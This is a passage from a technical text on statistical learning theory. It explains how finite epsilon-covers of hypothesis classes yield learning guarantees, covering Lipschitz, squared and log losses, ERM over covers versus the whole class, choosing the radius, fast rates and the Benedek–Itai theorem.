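The cut-off 0.3 is a worst case for this grid. A cut-off at 0.25 would give no gap, and with clean labels the average gap over all cut-offs in [0,1] is 0.025, or half of ε.

The bound is also tight for other classes when the labels are noiseless. If a hypothesis h in H produces the labels, the risk of any g is ρ(g, h) and the least risk in H is 0. The gap between the least risk in C and the least risk in H is then the distance from h to the nearest member of C. If C covers H at radius ε but at no smaller radius, we can choose h so that this gap is ε or arbitrarily close to it. So no bound that depends only on the radius can improve on the lemma.

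### Losses with bounded slope

When hypotheses output real numbers, the distance-error bound depends on how fast the loss changes with the prediction. A loss ℓ is L-Lipschitz in the prediction if |ℓ(u, y) − ℓ(v, y)| ≤ L|u − v| for every label y and all predictions u and v. Then

|R(h) − R(g)| ≤ E|ℓ(h(x), y) − ℓ(g(x), y)| ≤ L · E|h(x) − g(x)|.

A cover of radius ε in the average absolute distance therefore has a gap of at most Lε. The same holds for covers in the root-mean-square and sup distances, because these distances are never smaller than the average absolute distance. To keep the gap within a given value, we set the radius to that value divided by L.

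The logistic loss ln(1 + exp(−ys)), for a label y of −1 or 1 and a real-valued score s, has a slope of at most 1, so L = 1. Sutherland combines this with the fact that, for inputs of length at most 1, a cover of the parameter vectors is also a sup cover of the scores w·x. With a parameter cover of radius 0.05, the logistic risk of the best hypothesis in the cover is therefore at most 0.05 higher than that of the best in the class.

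The same argument applies to classification. For outputs and labels of 0 and 1, the zero-one loss is |h(x) − y|, which has L = 1, and the average absolute distance is the disagreement distance. L can be larger when errors have unequal costs. If failing to predict a battery's shutdown costs 20 and a false alarm costs 1, then L = 20, and two classifiers that disagree on 5% of inputs can differ in risk by as much as 1.

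*A short introduction to statistical learning theory* assumes that the loss on every example changes by at most a constant times the distance. Kakade covers the losses directly, choosing representatives so that every hypothesis has one whose loss is within a fixed amount of its own at every x and y. Because both conditions apply to every example, they are stronger than a bound on average loss and also control the empirical risk on any sample.

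### Squared loss

For the squared loss R(h) = E[(h(x) − y)²], a better bound comes from taking the root. The quantity √R(h) is the root-mean-square distance between the predictions and the labels, so it obeys the triangle inequality. If g lies within ε of h in the root-mean-square distance, then √R(g) ≤ √R(h) + ε, and squaring gives

R(g) ≤ (ε + √R(h))² = R(h) + 2ε√R(h) + ε².

If the best risk in H is zero, the gap is at most ε², or 0.0025 at ε = 0.05. If the best risk is 0.04, the gap is at most 0.0225 at the same ε. Squared loss is 2-Lipschitz for predictions and labels in [0,1], so the general argument gives a bound of 0.1 in both cases.

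The bound is attainable. Let the label always be 0, let H contain the constant predictions from 0.2 to 0.25, and let the cover consist of 0.25 alone. The best risk in H is 0.04 and the risk of 0.25 is 0.0625, a difference of exactly 0.0225. In this example, the representative g errs in the same direction as the best hypothesis, but by more. If instead the best hypothesis predicts the average label at each input, the cross term vanishes because the label noise averages to zero. The gap is then at most ε², even when the labels are very noisy.

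Squared loss satisfies the triangle inequality only up to a factor of 2. Hopkins and colleagues study losses that satisfy ℓ(y₁, y₃) ≤ c(ℓ(y₁, y₂) + ℓ(y₂, y₃)) for some constant c. They measure the distance between two hypotheses by the average loss between their outputs and get the bound R(g) ≤ cR(h) + cε. When c > 1, this bound approaches cR(h) rather than R(h) as ε shrinks. Taking the square root fixes this for squared loss, but for some other losses the factor c is unavoidable.

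The example uses labels that are pairs (b, r). The loss between two labels is 0 if their first entries agree, 1 if only their second entries agree, and c if neither agrees. Let H contain all functions whose first entry is always 0. Any two members of H are at distance zero, so any one of them covers the class at every radius. But if every true label has first entry 1, a hypothesis that always gets the second entry right has risk 1, while one that never does has risk c. With c = 10, the best hypothesis in the cover can therefore have a risk 9 higher than the best in the class, even at radius zero.

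This can happen because some pairs of different labels have zero loss between them. If there are finitely many labels and every mistake has a positive loss, Hopkins and colleagues recover a bound on how much the risks of h and g differ. A small average loss between h and g then means that they agree on most inputs, and their risks differ by at most that average loss times the ratio of the largest loss to the smallest positive loss.

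### Where the distance-error bound fails

The classifiers sign(wx) on the real line with w = 0.001 and w = −0.001 have parameters only 0.002 apart, but they give opposite labels to every nonzero input. If one is right on all of these inputs, the other is wrong on all of them. Making the parameter grid finer does not help, because parameters with opposite signs can be arbitrarily close together. Sutherland calls some form of Lipschitz condition "definitely necessary" for the covering argument, and the sign function does not satisfy one because it jumps at zero.

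One repair is to use the ramp loss, which replaces the jump in the zero-one loss with a slope. With labels −1 and 1, the margin of w on an example (x, y) is y(w·x), which is positive when w predicts the label correctly. For a width γ > 0, the ramp loss is 1 if the margin is zero or negative, 0 if it is at least γ, and 1 − margin/γ in between. As a function of the margin, this loss has Lipschitz constant 1/γ. If inputs have length at most 1, the best hypothesis in a parameter cover of radius ε therefore has ramp risk at most ε/γ above the best in the class.

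With γ = 0.1 and inputs in [−1, 1], the parameters 0.001 and −0.001 have ramp losses between 0.99 and 1 on every example, so their risks are now close. The price is that a classifier that labels every input correctly, but with tiny margins, has nearly the worst possible ramp risk. Since the ramp loss is never below the zero-one loss, it still yields a guarantee about errors. If v is the representative of w, then

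P( sign(v·x) ≠ y ) ≤ P( y(w·x) < γ ) + ε/γ.

The representative is thus nearly as good as w on the condition that w clears the margin γ on most examples.

The other fix is to measure the distance between the classifiers instead of their parameters. On the line, leaving out w = 0, there are only two classifiers, so w = 1 and w = −1 form a cover of radius zero. In the plane, if the inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, two classifiers sign(w·x) disagree with probability equal to the angle between their parameter vectors divided by π. Twenty evenly spaced directions therefore form a cover at ε = 0.05. *Smoothed Online Learning for Prediction in Piecewise Affine Systems* (2023) constructs such covers for classifiers of the form sign(w·x + b), pairing each representative with a region that contains its disagreements with the classifiers it represents. With p input variables and offsets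 b between −B and B, a volume argument bounds the number of pairs by (3/ε)^p · B/ε.

A cover built for one input distribution can also fail on another. Suppose the cover is again the thresholds 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95, but the inputs are uniform between 0.25 and 0.35. A true cut-off at 0.3 splits the inputs in half, but every threshold in the cover gives them all the same label. Each therefore has risk 1/2, while the best threshold in the class has risk 0. Every finite grid has this problem for some distribution, because all the inputs can lie between two neighbouring grid points.

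The covering premise fails here because the grid has radius 0.05 under uniform inputs but 0.5 under the actual ones. Using the disagreement distance for the actual distribution fixes this. The representatives then go at that distribution's 5th, 15th, …, 95th percentiles, which here are 0.255, 0.265, …, 0.345. There are still ten of them, and the gap is again at most 0.05.

If the input distribution changes after we build the cover, a bounded density ratio limits how far apart a hypothesis h and its representative can be. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, call a distribution σ-smooth if every set of inputs has at most 1/σ times its probability under the uniform distribution. So if h and its representative disagree with probability at most ε under the uniform distribution, they disagree with probability at most ε/σ under a σ-smooth one.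 Uniform inputs between 0.25 and 0.35 are ten times as dense as uniform inputs on [0,1], so σ = 0.1 and the bound is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, which equals the gap in the example. A cover of radius σε = 0.005 would restore the original guarantee, but it takes 100 thresholds instead of 10.

The reference distribution need not be uniform, and *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) extends its results to any known base distribution. The ratio of the new input distribution to the reference distribution must still be bounded. Otherwise, half of the new inputs could fall on a single point that had probability zero before, and two hypotheses at distance zero could then differ in risk by 1/2. A change in the labels alone causes no problem, because the disagreement distance does not depend on them.

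Log loss fails for a different reason. It equals −ln u, where u is the probability that the hypothesis assigned to the label that occurred. Suppose the label is 1 with probability 0.01 at every input, h predicts this probability, and its representative g predicts 0. The predictions differ by 0.01 everywhere, so g is a representative even in the sup distance. The risk of h is 0.056, but the risk of g is infinite because the label 1 sometimes occurs. The slope of −ln u is −1/u, which is unbounded near zero. *Online Nonparametric Regression with General Loss Functions* (2015) attributes the failure of its general method on log loss to this "exploding Lipschitz constant".

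*Logistic Regression* (2018) clips every prediction to the interval [τ, 1 − τ]. This gives the loss a Lipschitz constant of 1/τ, but adds up to ln(1/(1 − τ)) to the loss of hypotheses whose confident predictions were correct. The gap between the best hypothesis in the cover and the best in the class is then at most ε/τ + ln(1/(1 − τ)). At ε = 0.01, this bound is about 0.2 even with the best choice of τ.

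Wu, Heidari and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Regret Bounds for Log-loss via a Truncated Bayesian Algorithm*, get a much smaller gap by adjusting all predictions slightly. They replace g(x) with

g̃(x) = (g(x) + ε)/(1 + 2ε).

If h(x) ≤ g(x) + ε, then h(x) is at most (1 + 2ε) times g̃(x), and the same calculation works for the probability of the label 0. So the log loss of g̃ exceeds that of h by at most ln(1 + 2ε) ≤ 2ε on every example. At ε = 0.01 this bound is 0.02 instead of 0.2. In the example, g̃ predicts 0.0098 and its risk agrees with that of h to five decimal places.

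The adjustment amounts to mixing g with a coin toss, with weight 2ε/(1 + 2ε) on the coin toss. *High-Probability Risk Bounds via Sequential Predictors* (2023) mixes probability densities in the same way and shows that adding any reference density with weight μ ≤ 1/2 raises the log loss by at most 2μ. Wu and colleagues also compare the two repairs in online prediction, where an algorithm predicts T labels one after another and competes with the best hypothesis in the class. For a Lipschitz class with p parameters, earlier work with clipping had bounded the extra total loss by about 2p ln(T/p), and smoothing halves this bound. The adjusted representatives may lie outside H, so they form an external cover. The loss of h can still be infinitely worse than that of g̃, because the bound holds in only one direction, but the lemma requires only that the representative not be much worse than h.

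### The cover loses realisability

Even if H contains a hypothesis with zero risk, C may not. The best member of C can err on a fraction ε of inputs, and an algorithm that searches C for a perfect fit to the sample may find none.

When the labels are clean and the true cut-off is 0.3, the threshold 0.25 in the ten-member grid fits the sample perfectly only if no input falls between 0.25 and 0.3, and 0.35 does so only if none falls between 0.3 and 0.35. The other members fit perfectly only when one of these two does. In a sample of 100 uniform inputs, the chance that some member fits perfectly is 2 × 0.95¹⁰⁰ − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1.2%. A search of the grid for a perfect fit therefore fails for nearly 99% of samples, although H contains a perfect hypothesis and the cover satisfies the lemma.

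ERM avoids the problem because it does not require a perfect fit. The finite-class guarantee for the realisable case, which holds with ln(N/δ)/α examples, no longer applies directly, because its proof assumes that some member of the finite set has risk zero. The fast rate is still achievable. *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning* (2019) recounts Benedek and Itai's 1991 result that a cover of radius α/2 is enough to learn any target in the class from on the order of (ln N(α/2) + ln(1/δ))/α labelled examples. An algorithm then has to separate members with risk at most α/2 from members with risk above α, so it can tolerate a few mistakes on the sample.

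A much finer cover makes a perfect fit likely again. At ε = 0.0005, which takes 1,000 thresholds, the representative of the true cut-off labels all n = 100 examples correctly with probability at least 95%. A perfect fit is likely only when ε is small compared with 1/n.

### Sufficient premises and necessary ones

For a single learning problem, the premises are stronger than necessary, because the proof uses the covering premise only for h* and the distance-error bound only for h* and its representative. If the true cut-off is 0.3, a set containing only the threshold 0.3 has a gap of zero, although its radius as a cover of all thresholds is 0.7. If we know that the cut-off lies between 0.2 and 0.4, the thresholds 0.25 and 0.35 are enough at ε = 0.05. Hopkins and colleagues use this weaker requirement in an algorithm that draws a random finite set, which is likely to contain a hypothesis close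 to h* but may contain none close to some other hypotheses in H.

Two hypotheses can have similar risks without being close. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017) shows that classifiers with error rates a and b, both below 1/2, can disagree on anything from |a − b| to a + b of the inputs. Two classifiers that each err on 10% of inputs may be identical, or they may err on separate inputs and disagree on 20%. In the second case their risks are still equal, but neither could represent the other in a cover of radius below 0.2.

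We could exploit such coincidences only if we knew the labels in advance. Suppose instead that the input distribution is fixed and that a finite set C must have a gap of at most ε for every possible labelling. If some h in H produces the labels, the gap is the distance from h to the nearest member of C. This distance must be at most ε for every h in H, so C is an ε-cover.

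## From one finite cover to a learning guarantee

The finite-class guarantee bounds the estimation error of ERM over a finite set, and the approximation lemma bounds the error from replacing a class with its cover. Adding the two bounds gives a guarantee for infinite classes.

### ERM over the cover

Let ρ satisfy the distance-error bound on H, let the loss lie between 0 and 1, and write R* for the infimum of the risk over H. Let C be an epsilon-cover of H with N(ε) members, and let ĥ be the member of C with the lowest empirical risk on n examples. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

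R(ĥ) ≤ R* + ε + 2√( ln(2N(ε)/δ) / (2n) ).

To prove this, let t be the square root in the last term. The finite-class guarantee implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, ERM returns a member of C whose risk is at most 2t above the least risk in C. The approximation lemma bounds that least risk by R* + ε.

To guarantee an excess risk of α, we can allow half of it for each source of error. Setting ε = α/2 and t = α/4 gives the sample size

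n ≥ 8 ln(2N(α/2)/δ)/α².

For thresholds under uniform inputs, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the cover has ten members and 4,794 examples are enough. Counting 64-bit thresholds gave a bound of 9,611 examples.

The equal split is convenient but uses more examples than necessary. The radius affects the sample size only through the logarithm of N(ε), while the sample size is proportional to 1/t², so it is better to allocate most of α to estimation. With ε = 0.005, the cover has 100 thresholds instead of ten, but 2t can be as large as 0.095, and 1,839 examples are enough.

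The same calculation works for a class with 100 parameters, each between 0 and 1, if the loss changes by at most the largest change in any one parameter. Ten grid values per parameter (0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95) put every parameter vector within 0.05 of a grid point. The cover has 10¹⁰⁰ members, but the logarithm of 2N/δ is only about 234, so the sample size is about 187,000. With 45 grid values per parameter, the sample size falls to about 97,300. The theorem gives a sufficient sample size but no practical way to find the minimiser, since no computer could test 10¹⁰⁰ hypotheses one by one.

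Lugosi and Nobel (1998), in *Adaptive Model Selection Using Empirical Complexities*, analyse the same procedure and bound its expected excess risk by ε + √(2 ln N(ε)/n). They require each hypothesis to have a representative whose loss is within ε of its own at every input and label. They call the method "simple but suboptimal", because such a cover can be much larger than the actual distribution requires.

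### Why the cover must come before the labels

Hoeffding's inequality holds for a hypothesis chosen without looking at the sample. The members of C may therefore depend on n, α, a known input distribution or separate data, but not on the labelled examples that ERM uses to choose among them.

Kulkarni's class, which consists of all non-empty finite subsets of [0,1] and the whole interval, shows what goes wrong if the cover is not fixed in advance. Suppose the inputs are uniform and each label is 1 with probability 0.6, regardless of the input. The whole interval labels everything 1 and has risk 0.4. A finite set labels almost every input 0 and has risk 0.6. The whole interval and any one finite set form a two-member cover of radius zero. If we fix this cover in advance, say with the set {0.5}, then 877 examples guarantee that ERM has an excess risk of at most 0.1 with probability 95%. Only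 the whole interval has excess risk that low, so ERM returns it with at least that probability.

Now suppose we pick the finite set after seeing the sample, and let it contain exactly the inputs labeled 1. The pair is still a two-member cover of radius zero. But the finite set makes no mistakes on the sample, while the whole interval errs on every input labeled 0. ERM therefore returns the finite set, whose excess risk is 0.2 however large the sample. The proof fails at the union bound, which now has to include every finite set that some sample could have led us to pick.

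Lugosi and Nobel avoid the problem by splitting the data. They build the cover from the first half and use the second half to choose a member of it. Given the first half, the cover is a fixed finite set and the remaining n/2 examples are independent of it, so the finite-class guarantee applies. If the cover is built with the disagreement distance, which ignores labels, the first half can be unlabelled.

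### ERM over the whole class

In practice people usually minimise the empirical risk over H itself. Logistic regression, for example, has a convex objective that standard optimisers handle well, and restricting them to a grid would only make the task harder. A cover can still serve in the proof. Let ĥ now be the ERM hypothesis in H, let h* be the best hypothesis in H, and let c(ĥ) be the representative of ĥ. Then

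R(ĥ) ≤ R(c(ĥ)) + ε ≤ R̂(c(ĥ)) + t + ε ≤ R̂(ĥ) + t + 2ε ≤ R̂(h*) + t + 2ε ≤ R(h*) + 2t + 2ε.

The first step uses the distance-error bound, and the second uses the accuracy of the empirical risks in C. The third requires ĥ and its representative to have similar average losses on the sample. The fourth holds because ĥ minimises the empirical risk, and the last applies Hoeffding's inequality to the single hypothesis h*. There are N(ε) + 1 ≤ 2N(ε) one-sided events, so the earlier value of t still works.

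The excess risk is at most 2ε + 2t, compared with ε + 2t for ERM over the cover. In the example with 100 parameters, taking ε = t = 0.025 requires 20 grid values per parameter and about 243,000 examples, up from 187,000.

Kakade uses the same cover to show that the gap between empirical and true risk is at most 2ε + t for every h in H at once. The bound therefore also applies to hypotheses that are not exact minimisers, such as those an optimiser returns when it stops early. *Generalization bounds using covering number* (2019) gives a version for losses that change by at most K times the distance. It sets t = ε, which makes the gap at most (2K + 1)ε.

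The third step is the extra requirement of this route, and closeness on average does not imply it because ĥ depends on the sample. In the example with finite sets, ERM over H always returns a finite set containing the inputs labelled 1. Its distance from the representative {0.5} is zero, but they disagree on about 60% of the inputs in the sample. ERM over the whole class therefore has an excess risk of 0.2 at every sample size, although ERM over the two-member cover fixed in advance succeeds with 877 examples.

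A pointwise cover, whose representatives match the loss of each hypothesis to within ε at every input and label, avoids the problem. Linear predictors with a Lipschitz loss have one. For logistic regression with p parameters, where the inputs and the parameter vector have length at most 1, Sutherland obtains an excess risk of at most

(1/√n) · ( 0.71 + ½√(p ln(72n)) + √(2 ln(2/δ)) ).

With 10 parameters, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this is 0.092.

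Thresholds have no finite pointwise cover, but brackets can take its place. The representatives are the 100 thresholds 0.005, 0.015, …, 0.995, and [0,1] is divided into 200 pieces of length 0.005. A threshold and its representative disagree only inside one of these pieces. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to each piece, shows that with high probability no piece contains more than a fraction 0.005 + t of the sample. The third step now adds ε + t instead of ε, so the excess risk is at most 2ε + 3t. The bound involves 100 events for the representatives, 200 for the pieces and one for h*. With t = 0.03, the excess risk is at most 0.1, and 4,835 examples are enough. The bound for ERM over only the 100 representatives required 1,839. Both numbers come from upper bounds, and ERM over all thresholds may need fewer examples than its bound requires.

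### Choosing the radius

With n examples, the bound for ERM over the cover is ε + √(2 ln(2N(ε)/δ)/n). As ε grows, the first term grows and the second shrinks. Lugosi and Nobel choose the radius at which their versions of the two terms are equal. The resulting bound is at most twice the smallest one any radius gives, because at any other radius one of the terms is at least as large as their common value.

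With p parameters between 0 and 1 and a loss that changes by at most the largest parameter change, N(ε) is about (1/(2ε))^p. Taking ε = 1/√n makes the logarithm of N(ε) at most (p/2) ln n, so the excess risk is of order

√( p ln n / n ).

Sutherland notes that a radius much smaller than 1/√n cannot improve this rate, since the estimation term is already at least of order 1/√n and grows as the cover gets finer. The exact radius makes little difference. With 100 parameters, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.106 with 16 grid values per parameter, 0.099 with 45 and 0.104 with 159. Combining covers of several radii in one proof removes the ln n factor.

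For classes without a fixed number of parameters, the radius matters much more. If the metric entropy is of order ε^(−q), the two terms are equal when ε² is of order ε^(−q)/n, so the best radius and the excess risk are both of order

n^(−1/(2+q)).

Halving the excess risk then takes about 2^(2+q) times as many examples. For Lipschitz functions of q input variables, whose metric entropy grows at this rate, the factor is 8 for one variable and 4,096 for ten.

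In one example, the hypotheses are the 1-Lipschitz functions on [0,1] with f(0) = 0, and the loss is between 0 and 1 and 1-Lipschitz in the prediction. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the 2²⁰ zigzag functions form a cover of radius 0.05, and 14,042 examples are enough. For α = 0.05, the cover has 2⁴⁰ members and 100,528 examples are enough, about seven times as many. The effect of halving α approaches a factor of eight as α shrinks, because ln(2/δ) becomes negligible next to the logarithm of the cover's size.

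### Faster rates for squared and log loss

The square root in the estimation term comes from the random error in an average of n losses, which is of order 1/√n. But ERM only compares hypotheses, and for some loss functions the difference between two hypotheses' losses is much less noisy than either loss alone.

For squared loss, suppose H contains f*, the function that predicts the average label at each input. Statisticians call such a class well-specified. The labels may still be noisy, so the risk of f* need not be zero. Let D(h) be the average of (h(x) − f*(x))², which equals the excess risk of h. The difference between the losses of h and f* on one example is

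(h(x) − y)² − (f*(x) − y)² = (h(x) − f*(x)) (h(x) + f*(x) − 2y).

If predictions and labels lie in [0,1], the second factor is at most 2 in absolute value, so the variance of the difference is at most 4D(h). The average difference over the sample has mean D(h) and standard deviation at most 2√(D(h)/n). For h to have a smaller average loss on the sample than f*, this average must fall below its mean by at least √(nD(h))/2 standard deviations. This is unlikely to happen for any of the N hypotheses with D(h) well above (ln N)/n.

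Bernstein's inequality, a version of Hoeffding's that accounts for variance, makes this precise. If f* is one of the N hypotheses, then ERM has excess risk at most α with probability at least 1 − δ once n ≥ (28/3) ln(N/δ)/α. For N = 1,000, α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 9,244 examples, compared with 211,933 from the general guarantee.

In a well-specified class, the approximation error of a root-mean-square cover is at most ε², so the total excess risk is of order ε² + ln N(ε)/n.

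Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, use the same trade-off for log loss. They study algorithms that make a sequence of n decisions and learn from the outcomes, and they assume that a known class contains the true model of how outcomes depend on decisions. Their measure of how hard it is to estimate the model is the minimum over ε of

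ln N(ε) + ε²n.

This is the total error over all n rounds, so dividing by n gives the error per round. Foster and colleagues find that the minimum is of order p, up to logarithmic factors, for models with p parameters, and of order n^(q/(2+q)) when the metric entropy is of order ε^(−q).

Foster and colleagues measure closeness by the Hellinger distance, whose square is the sum over outcomes of (√a − √b)², where a and b are the probabilities that the two models assign to the outcome. Under log loss, a small error in a probability also increases the expected loss roughly in proportion to the square of the error. If the true probability of a label is 0.5, predicting 0.6 adds 0.020 to the expected loss, and predicting 0.51 adds only 0.0002. To keep probabilities away from zero, they mix a small amount of a fixed reference distribution into every representative, as Wu and colleagues did with a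 coin toss. This multiplies the ε²n term by a factor of order ln n.

The algorithm averages the predictions of all the representatives instead of selecting one, and gives more weight to those that have predicted well so far. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a short proof that, with N hypotheses, the total log loss of this mixture exceeds that of the best hypothesis by at most ln N. The algorithm starts with equal weights and, after each example, multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to the observed label. The product of the mixture's probabilities for all n observed labels then equals the average of the corresponding products for the N hypotheses, which is at least 1/N times the largest of them. Taking negative logarithms gives the bound. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, averaging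 the n successive mixtures gives a single predictor with an expected excess risk of at most (ln N)/n, even if the class is not well-specified.

ERM cannot match this in general. Suppose the loss is squared loss, one hypothesis always predicts 0, the other always predicts 1, and each label is 1 with probability 0.505. The second hypothesis has the lower risk by 0.01. With 10,000 examples, the 0s outnumber the 1s in about 16% of samples, and ERM then picks the wrong hypothesis. Its expected excess risk is therefore about 0.0016, whereas ln 2/n is about 0.00007. A mixture can predict about 0.5, which has a risk of 0.25, roughly half that of either hypothesis.

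Maximum likelihood, which is ERM for log loss, also reaches a fast rate when the class contains the true distribution. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) runs it over the whole class and uses a cover only in the proof. Each representative must assign every label a log-probability within ε of that assigned by the hypothesis it represents. The total error over n examples, in squared Hellinger distance, is of order nε + ln(N(ε)/δ). The bound is now linear in ε, but with p parameters this adds little to the bound, since we can take ε = 1/n.

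| Setting | Excess risk or error, up to constants | With p parameters | With metric entropy ε^(−q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded Lipschitz loss, no assumption on the labels | ε + √(ln N(ε)/n) | √(p ln n / n) | n^(−1/(2+q)) |
| Maximum likelihood over H, pointwise cover of log-probabilities | ε + ln N(ε)/n | p ln n / n | n^(−1/(1+q)) |
| Squared loss, well-specified class | ε² + ln N(ε)/n | p ln n / n | n^(−2/(2+q)) |

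*Tight Stochastic Sequential Covers for General VC Classes with Unknown i.i.d. Features* (2026) also uses a very fine cover. Each hypothesis predicts one of two probabilities, depending on how a binary classifier labels the input. If the classifiers have VC dimension d, a cover of radius 1/n has n^(O(d+1)) members. Averaging over this cover gives a total excess log loss of order d ln n over n rounds. Direct averaging is slow when d is large, but for half-planes an exact algorithm takes on the order of n⁶ operations.

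The rate in the last row of the table is often the best possible. *On the Variance, Admissibility, and Stability of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2023) recalls that, for convex classes with Gaussian label noise and under mild conditions, the smallest worst-case error any method can achieve is of order ε², where ε solves ln N(ε) = nε². ERM over the whole class does not always reach this rate. For convex bounded classes, with entropy measured by brackets, *On the Minimal Error of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2021) finds that ERM over H is optimal when q < 2 but may not be when q > 2.

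In the second regime, ERM over a finite set can do better than ERM over the full class. *Set structured global empirical risk minimizers are rate optimal in general dimensions* (2019) attributes the full-class ERM's suboptimality to its search over the entire class, and notes that least squares over a largest packing of the right radius typically attains the optimal rate. Size alone does not make ERM suboptimal, though: the class of functions of three or more variables that are monotone in each is well past the boundary of the second regime, but ERM over the whole class is still optimal up to logarithmic factors.

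The assumption that the class is well-specified also matters more for large classes. *Empirical entropy, minimax regret and minimax risk* (2013) shows that for q < 2 the rate n^(−2/(2+q)) holds under squared loss with or without this assumption. For q > 2, the best rate for excess risk is generally slower without it, and the paper's method attains n^(−1/q). At q = 4, the rate is n^(−1/3) with the assumption, and the method attains n^(−1/4) without it.

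### Covers of every radius at once

Choosing the radius in advance requires knowing how N(ε) grows, and even then the best choice depends on the unknown distribution. An algorithm can instead search covers of all radii together if it penalizes each hypothesis by an amount that grows with the size of the cover it comes from.

Take covers C₁, C₂, … with radii 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and write N_k for the size of C_k. Give C_k the share δ/2^k of the failure probability, and divide this share equally among its members. The shares add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every g in every C_k satisfies |R̂(g) − R(g)| ≤ pen(g), where

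pen(g) = √( (ln(2N_k/δ) + k ln 2) / (2n) ).

Let ĥ be the hypothesis that minimises R̂(g) + pen(g) over the whole list. For every g in the list,

R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + pen(ĥ) ≤ R̂(g) + pen(g) ≤ R(g) + 2 pen(g).

The excess risk is therefore at most ε + 2 pen for the best radius on the list, even though the algorithm is not given that radius. The search is finite because the penalty eventually exceeds R̂(g) + pen(g) for some hypothesis g already tested.

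For thresholds under uniform inputs, C₁ contains only 0.5, C₂ contains 0.25 and 0.75, and C_k has 2^(k−1) members. At α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the best guarantee for an arbitrary threshold comes from C₇, which has 64 members, and requires 2,989 examples. Fixing C₇ in advance would have required 1,847, so leaving the choice of cover open takes about 1,100 more examples. But if the best threshold is 0.5, C₁ already contains it, and 877 examples are enough even if no one knew this beforehand.

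*Minimum complexity density estimation* (Barron and Cover, 1991) derived the method from data compression. We can describe a data set by naming a probability distribution g from a countable list, using L(g) bits, and then encoding the data with the code that is shortest on average if g is true, which takes about log₂(1/g(data)) bits. The paper's estimator picks the g with the smallest total length. The code lengths L(g) must satisfy the Kraft inequality, which requires the sum of 2^(−L(g)) to be at most 1. The failure shares above obey the same rule, with L(g) = k + log₂ N_k, where the first k bits identify the cover and the rest identify the member.

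For independent data from a distribution P, Barron and Cover bound the estimator's rate of convergence by the "index of resolvability",

min over g of { L(g)/n + D(P‖g) },

where D(P‖g) is the relative entropy, the extra expected log loss from using g when P is true. If the list is a single cover with equal code lengths, L(g) is its metric entropy in bits, and the index expresses the same trade-off as ln N(ε) + ε²n. Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, explains that L(g) can be read as a code length, as the negative logarithm of a prior probability or as a metric entropy. Barron's list includes networks of every size, so the same penalty also selects the number of nodes.

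Barron, Huang and colleagues (2008), in *MDL, Penalized Likelihood, and Statistical Risk*, show how the best spacing for a parameter grid depends on the smoothness of the likelihood. If a parameter error of size s can increase the loss on each example in proportion to s, the best spacing is of order 1/n, and describing p parameters takes about p log₂ n bits. If the increase is proportional to s², a spacing of order 1/√n is enough and the description takes half as many bits. They also extend the method to penalised likelihood over an uncountable class. A penalty is valid if every f in the class has a representative whose code length, plus the loss from replacing f with it, is at most the penalty on f. As with ERM over the whole class, the cover then appears only in the proof. Zhang (2006), in *From ε-Entropy to KL-Entropy*, sharpened some of the classical convergence results for such estimators.

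Barron and Cover's approach requires each class to have finite sup covers, fixed before the data arrive. Lugosi and Nobel instead build the covers from the first half of the sample and choose among them with a penalty on the second half. Their bound adapts to the actual distribution, but they note that finding minimal covers is generally computationally infeasible.

A single finite cover can sometimes adapt to an unknown noise level without a worse rate. In classification, the noise level is how often the probability of label 1 is close to 1/2. The best possible rate depends on it, and it is usually unknown. *On Excess Risk Convergence Rates of Neural Network Classifiers* (2023) recounts that early methods achieved this rate by either searching the entire class or using a finite set tuned to the noise level. In 2004, Tsybakov achieved it by ERM over one finite cover, and building that cover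 requires knowing only the bracketing entropy of the class.

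## Learning when the input distribution is known

ERM over a cover works only if the cover is fixed before the labels arrive, and a learner who knows the input distribution can always do this. Gyora Benedek and Alon Itai studied the case where only the labeling rule is unknown in 1988 and again in *Learnability with respect to fixed distributions* (1991). In this setting, finite covers are both necessary and sufficient for learning.

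### The theorem of Benedek and Itai

Let P be the known input distribution, ρ the disagreement distance under P, and h* the member of H that produces the labels, without noise. The risk of a rule g is ρ(g, h*). The class H is learnable under P if, for every α, δ > 0, some algorithm and some sample size n give risk at most α with probability at least 1 − δ for every h* in H. The sample size may depend on P, α and δ but not on h*, and the algorithm may return a rule outside H. Benedek and Itai proved that H is learnable under P exactly when H has a finite ε-cover under ρ for every ε > 0.

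Kulkarni states the theorem with explicit sample sizes. An algorithm that returns the member of a smallest α/2-cover with the fewest mistakes succeeds once

n ≥ (32/α) ln(N(α/2)/δ),

and no algorithm succeeds with fewer than log₂((1 − δ)N(2α)) examples.

The general guarantee for ERM over a cover has α² in the denominator because Hoeffding's inequality treats every average of n losses as if its standard deviation were 1/(2√n). If a hypothesis has risk r, the fraction of the sample it gets wrong has a standard deviation of at most √(r/n), which is much smaller when r is small. The relative Chernoff bound uses this. For any s between 0 and 1, the fraction is at most (1 − s)r with probability at most exp(−nrs²/2), and at least (1 + s)r with probability at most exp(−nrs²/3).

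Some member g of the cover has risk at most α/2. It errs on a fraction 3α/4 or more of the sample only if it makes at least 50% more mistakes than expected, which has probability at most exp(−nα/24). A bad member, with risk above α, errs on a fraction 3α/4 or less only if it makes at least 25% fewer mistakes than expected, which has probability at most exp(−nα/32). There are at most N(α/2) − 1 bad members, so the probability that any of these events happens is at most N(α/2) exp(−nα/32), which is at most δ at the stated sample size. If none of them happens, g makes fewer mistakes than every bad member, so the algorithm returns a hypothesis with risk at most α.

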